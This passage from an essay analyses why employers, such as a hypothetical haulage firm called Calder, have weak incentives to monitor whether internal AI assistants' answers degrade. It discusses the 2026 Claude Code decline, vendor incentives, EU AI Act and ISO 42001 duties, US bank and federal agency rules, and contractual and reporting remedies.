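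If monitoring prevented only half as many wrong answers, Calder would save £8,640 and would be right not to spend the £10,000. So the argument implies only that the people who decide on monitoring have the wrong incentives, not that more monitoring is always worthwhile.

### Does an employer have more reason to look than a seller?

The main objection is that an employer bears the losses from its own assistant's bad answers. When Ask Calder wastes a planner's time, Calder has already paid for that time, whereas a company that sells a chatbot loses money from bad answers only if customers notice and leave.

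Some employers do behave as the objection predicts. AMD's team analyzed months of its own Claude Code logs, though nobody required it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec also measured its own results, and that its chief executive, Dave Kennedy, put the drop in code quality at 47%. Nolan doesn't describe how the firm calculated this figure, so it is better evidence that TrustedSec was monitoring quality than that quality fell by that much.

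The objection is strong against the first premise. A finance director who saw the figures above could give IT the £10,000. But the losses consist of thousands of 20-minute delays that don't appear in any accounts, so the director probably won't see them.

The problem with the second premise is that the objection works only where the employer bears the loss. The employer pays when a coding assistant wastes a programmer's afternoon. But if Ask Calder tells the planner "16 weeks" and the planner believes it, the planner loses two weeks of paid leave. Calder, if anything, saves money, unless the mistake leads to a legal claim. An employer therefore has more reason to monitor a coding assistant than one that tells employees what they are entitled to.

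The third premise has the least evidence. A team that finds a fault early looks better than one whose director finds it first, and if the provider caused the fault, finding it clears the team of blame. Morgan Stanley's team checks its assistant every day, and its leader has talked publicly about the early faults. The premise is more plausible when the team wrote the faulty prompt or has just asked for a bigger budget.

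The objection hardly affects the fourth premise, because having a reason to look doesn't make looking easier. Other customers may find a fault in a provider's model, but they can't find an old handbook in Calder's folder.

Vendors also have an advantage of scale. In the example, monitoring costs Calder about £7 per employee. A vendor with a million users could spend a hundred times as much as Calder in total, at only £1 per user. An employer may therefore find fewer bad answers than a vendor does, even if it cares more about each one.

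The argument is fairly convincing for a large company where the assistant's team has its own budget and its managers see only that budget, but it is weak for a small firm whose owner uses the assistant every day.

### What each party gains or loses from detection

A model provider gains from finding a serious fault before its customers do, because some of them may cancel their subscriptions, as Claude Code users did in 2026. It gains much less from announcing a small decline that customers haven't noticed. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems and pointed to its postmortem.

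The software vendor wants Calder to renew its contract. Finding a fault that affects all its customers is worth the vendor's effort because one repair satisfies them all, but finding a fault in Calder's own documents is not, since it takes as much work and helps only one customer. The vendor also has little reason to tell Calder that last month's release made answers worse. If it supplies the quality dashboard as well as the assistant, it is evaluating its own product.

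Detecting a change can give the internal tool team evidence to use against the vendor or provider. It also creates work, because someone has to investigate every alarm, including the false ones. A team that doesn't monitor the assistant can truthfully tell its director that it knows of no problems.

Executives with adoption targets have a more direct conflict. Suppose Calder's operations director has promised the board that 80% of staff will use Ask Calder by December. Learning in November that its answers have got worse can only make that target harder to reach. Usage figures won't force the director to address the decline, because they can rise while employees pad their queries, as they did at the Chinese medical-device company with a quota. But the director may also have promised savings, which a worse assistant would put at risk. An executive who has to report a graded sample of answers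 alongside the adoption figure has a reason to want both to be good.

Risk and audit staff are the only people whose job is to find faults, and they lose little by finding one. But they mostly look for rule breaches, and few rules apply to an assistant that answers questions about hotel limits. They may also check the process without checking the answers. An auditor could confirm that IT runs its canary queries every week and miss that the expected answer on the hotel limit is out of date.

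Employees have the most to gain from correct answers, but reporting a bad one takes several minutes and mainly helps colleagues. This is a smaller version of IT's problem, and it adds to employees' other reasons for not reporting bad answers. Many correct the assistant's work themselves instead. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who work faster with AI but then have to fix its output. To the extent that this happens at Calder, the company already pays for a lot of checking but keeps no record of what the checks find.

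### The suspicion that providers cut quality to save computing power

According to Axios, many Claude Code users speculated in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, or "nerfed", Claude to save money or to free computing power for its newer model, Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged lowering the default reasoning level but denied doing so because of Mythos or a shortage of computing power. It has also said that it doesn't purposely degrade its models. In a statement quoted by Nolan, it acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", but attributed the Claude Code problems to specific technical causes.

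A provider can have a motive to cut quality. Reasoning takes computing power, and a customer on a flat monthly subscription pays the same however much the model reasons. If customers pay by the token, less reasoning also means less revenue, so the motive is weaker unless the provider is short of capacity and can sell the freed capacity to other customers. Axios reported that Anthropic had recently moved its large enterprise customers to usage-based pricing. Nolan also cites a claim in an internal OpenAI memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, but OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in saying so.

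Two of the three changes that Anthropic confirmed, lower default effort and shorter answers, fit the suspicion because they would save computing power. The third, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, made requests take more computing power, so a company trying to save it is unlikely to have chosen that change.

Outsiders could test part of the suspicion by sending the same tasks to the same model, with the same settings, at busy and quiet hours for several weeks, and recording the scores and the number of reasoning tokens. If both fell whenever the servers were busy, that would be strong evidence that load affects quality. If they stayed level, that would count against the theory, proposed by AMD's analyst, that Anthropic reduces reasoning at busy times, but a permanent cut in reasoning would still be possible.

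Even a clear link with load wouldn't establish a motive. Establishing one would take internal records, such as the proposal for the March 4 change, any estimate of the computing power it would save, and the capacity forecasts that managers had at the time. A court or an independent auditor could obtain these. The evidence so far supports Anthropic's admission that it traded some quality for speed, but doesn't establish that it did so because it was short of computing power.

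### What practitioners told NIST about incentives

Rao and colleagues recorded many remarks about incentives at NIST's three workshops in 2025. The remarks are participants' views, not measurements, and employers were a minority of participants. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, though people could choose more than one role.

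On competition, participants described a habit of moving fast and breaking things even where mistakes have serious consequences. One said developers need customers to ask for monitoring, because otherwise customers have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature. This could affect Calder directly, because the vendor has no commercial reason to build a record of prompt changes if no customer asks for one.

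Several participants called the cost of thorough monitoring a barrier, particularly for long AI agent tasks and for checks that need a person. One thought that either monitoring would have to become cheap enough to be practical or companies would have to accept the expense. Cost is less of a barrier for a simple document assistant, since a few hundred canary answers cost little and most of the expense is staff time.

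Participants said it was hard to hire experts and to train existing employees. One warned that an organization without enough experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". Another complained that a compliance office can take months to approve a study of users, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Calder could face the same delay if its legal department had to approve every new measure drawn from the logs.

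Participants also saw a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said much of the relevant information is proprietary. Those remarks concern reporting to outsiders, so they apply more to vendors and providers than to an IT team deciding whether to tell its own director. A more relevant remark came from a participant who asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

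Participants also named two measurement problems. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less informative once people try to control it. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. Counting queries is prone to both problems, because a manager can turn the count into a target and the software already provides it.

### How many companies monitor quality?

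Few good figures exist on how many employers check their assistants' answers. The closest is Gartner's estimate that companies had invested in observability tools for 15% of their generative AI deployments in early 2026, but Gartner sells advice to companies that buy such tools. Investing in a tool is also different from checking answers, since one company may use its tool only to watch speed and cost, while another may grade answers by hand without special software.

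Record-keeping may be patchy too. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. This is an expert's opinion, not a survey, so the claim that internal tools are monitored too little rests mainly on the argument about incentives.

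### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives monitoring duties to deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work, but only if the system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of such systems must:

- monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, and assign competent people to oversee it;
- inform the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system, if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights;
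- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

An employer could meet these duties and still miss a slow decline in answer quality. If the instructions for use cover only error messages and uptime, the employer might never have to grade an answer. Six months of logs also don't go back far enough to compare today's answers with those from a launch a year ago.

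Most internal assistants fall outside these duties. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that two of them concern employment. One is recruitment. The other covers making decisions about promotion, dismissal and similar matters, allocating tasks according to people's behavior or traits, and evaluating performance. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

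On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidance for consultation, including its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the key question for employment tools is whether the system materially influences decisions, even if a manager formally makes them. The drafts also cover a filter that exempts some listed uses in limited circumstances, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

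By this test, Ask Calder isn't high-risk when a planner uses it to check how much leave remains. A version that Calder set up to rank drivers for promotion almost certainly would be. Ask Calder is harder to classify when a manager pastes in a year of incident reports and asks for a summary before a driver's appraisal. The summary might influence the appraisal, but the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and Calder may never have intended this use.

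No employer has to follow Article 26 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for deployers' duties. The regulation attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

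Under the same regulation, if an employer puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An employer that launched a promotion-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 26 until it significantly changed the tool's design. Lawyers could argue over whether a provider's switch to a new model behind the same alias counts as such a change.

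Employers that use ordinary assistants must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a requirement that the regulation softened in July. Training may help the planner distrust a doubtful answer, but it doesn't measure whether answers are getting worse.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the TVS assistant

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI in an organization. It requires monitoring and measurement, internal audits and continual improvement, and it applies to any AI system the organization includes, high-risk or not. The organization largely decides what to measure.

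Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe an example at TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics firm that built its own internal assistant, Sidekick. The firm compared the standard's requirements with its existing management systems, such as the one for information security, and found that AI risks, monitoring, and continual improvement needed particular attention.

The firm began by monitoring usage. It counted more than 500 prompts in the first two months, March and April 2025, and more than 250 in the next two. Average response times peaked at 46 seconds on some dates. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as continued use. But prompt counts can't show whether use fell in May and June because the novelty had worn off, because people were busy with other work, or because the answers had disappointed them.

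As part of continual improvement, the firm interviewed 24 members of its IT department in March and April. Sixteen praised how Sidekick found information, and 13 said it gave too little technical detail, particularly about programs in an old, poorly documented language. The usage figures had not revealed this weakness. To detect a decline, the firm would have to repeat the interviews, as it plans to, and include people outside IT.

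A company could probably satisfy the standard with usage figures like these and still miss a slow decline in the quality of its assistant's answers. But the company might start grading answers if an auditor asks how it knows that the assistant still works.

### Rules for American banks and federal agencies

American bank regulators have long published guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends checking whether models, including those from vendors, still perform as expected. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed.

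A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, so the guidance doesn't cover an assistant like Morgan Stanley's. Even without the footnote, a document assistant would be a poor fit for the guidance, which defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. The guidance is also not enforceable on its own and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

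Regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to these tools despite the exclusion, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Regulators also plan to ask banks and others for information about generative AI. They had not done so as of July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The rule that comes closest to addressing slow decline applies to federal agencies. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test certain AI systems after deployment and to have people review them periodically. The monitoring must be designed to detect changes to the system, the data and the context in which people use it, which would include a new model, an outdated handbook and drivers who start sending four-word messages. Agencies must also give users a way to submit feedback, where appropriate,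 and have somebody who did not help develop the system review its impact assessment.

These requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. An assistant that helps staff find documents would rarely qualify. Pilot programs are exempt under some conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

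Each agency also decides which of its systems are high-impact. FedScoop reports that the Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI-powered records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and that the Department of Energy reclassified two systems. The new labels may well be correct, since managing records seldom decides anyone's rights. But the EPA no longer has to follow the special monitoring rules for this tool, which resembles an ordinary document assistant.

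| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers an ordinary document assistant? | Would following it reveal a slow decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless its purpose is high-risk | Only if the provider's instructions call for quality checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Yes, if the organization includes it | Only if the organization chooses to measure quality |
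| US bank guidance | In effect, not enforceable | No | Probably, if a bank applied the same principles voluntarily |
| OMB M-25-21 | In force for federal agencies | Rarely | Probably, for high-impact systems |

Calder, a haulage firm with an assistant for policy questions, would therefore have no specific legal duty under any of these rules to check whether the assistant's answers are getting worse.

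### Contracts that require notice of changes

An employer can obtain by contract some of what the law doesn't give it. Calder could require its vendor to:

- give two weeks' notice before changing the system prompt, the model or the search settings;
- pass on the model provider's own notices;
- keep the previous version available for a month;
- include version numbers in the logs.

M-25-21 likewise tells agencies to consider contract terms that prioritize performance monitoring. It also tells them to make sure vendors don't train their systems directly on the test data, which is the reason to keep some canary queries secret.

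Notice is useful mainly because it tells Calder when to run its canary queries. It wouldn't have prevented most of the faults at Anthropic. Anthropic could have warned customers about the lower default effort and the length limit, since both were deliberate. But nobody can give notice of a bug, and the routing error grew after a load-balancing change that engineers considered routine. If a vendor announced every routine change, Calder would get so many notices that it would stop reading them.

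Bargaining power is another limit. A firm with 1,400 employees can't expect a large model provider to rewrite its terms, but it may be able to get these promises from a smaller vendor before signing. A right to run its own tests would probably help Calder more than a long list of notices, because those tests can also catch changes the vendor doesn't know about.

### Independent testers and a separate budget

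Independent testers address the third premise of the argument, because a fault they find doesn't reflect badly on them. At Calder, the people who write the secret canary queries and grade real answers could report to the finance director. If the finance director also pays for their time, IT no longer pays for checks that benefit everyone else.

Independence alone isn't enough, because testers also need to understand the policies and have someone senior act on what they find. The quality of a review depends on its rigor, not on where the reviewers sit in the organization, according to the Federal Reserve's guidance. A separate team that runs the same 100 outdated questions every week would be worse than an IT team that keeps revising its questions. An independent team also costs more at a small firm, where the engineer who built the assistant may be the only person who understands its logs.

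### Reporting without blame

Airlines and hospitals have long used reporting systems that protect people who admit mistakes, because managers learn more when staff don't fear punishment. Calder could offer the same protection to the engineers who run Ask Calder and the employees who use it.

For engineers, the director could stop treating the number of known faults as a mark against the team, since that number rises when monitoring improves. The time from a fault's start to its repair is a better measure. The team can manipulate this too, because it usually estimates when the fault began, so somebody else should check a few cases against the logs. Paying a bonus for each fault found would be a mistake because it would encourage engineers to report trivial ones.

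Calder could promise employees in writing that nobody will use a reported conversation in an appraisal. The depot manager who has the assistant write the weekly safety summary might then report a bad draft. The promise wouldn't help an employee who never notices the error. It also depends on trust, so if a manager broke it once, the reports would probably stop.

Calder could start with the cheapest of these measures. It could ask for version numbers and notice of changes when the vendor's contract comes up for renewal, have HR keep a short list of secret questions, and include a graded sample of answers next to the adoption figure in the board's report. The sample would give the board a first estimate of what bad answers cost, which it needs to decide how much more monitoring is worth paying for.
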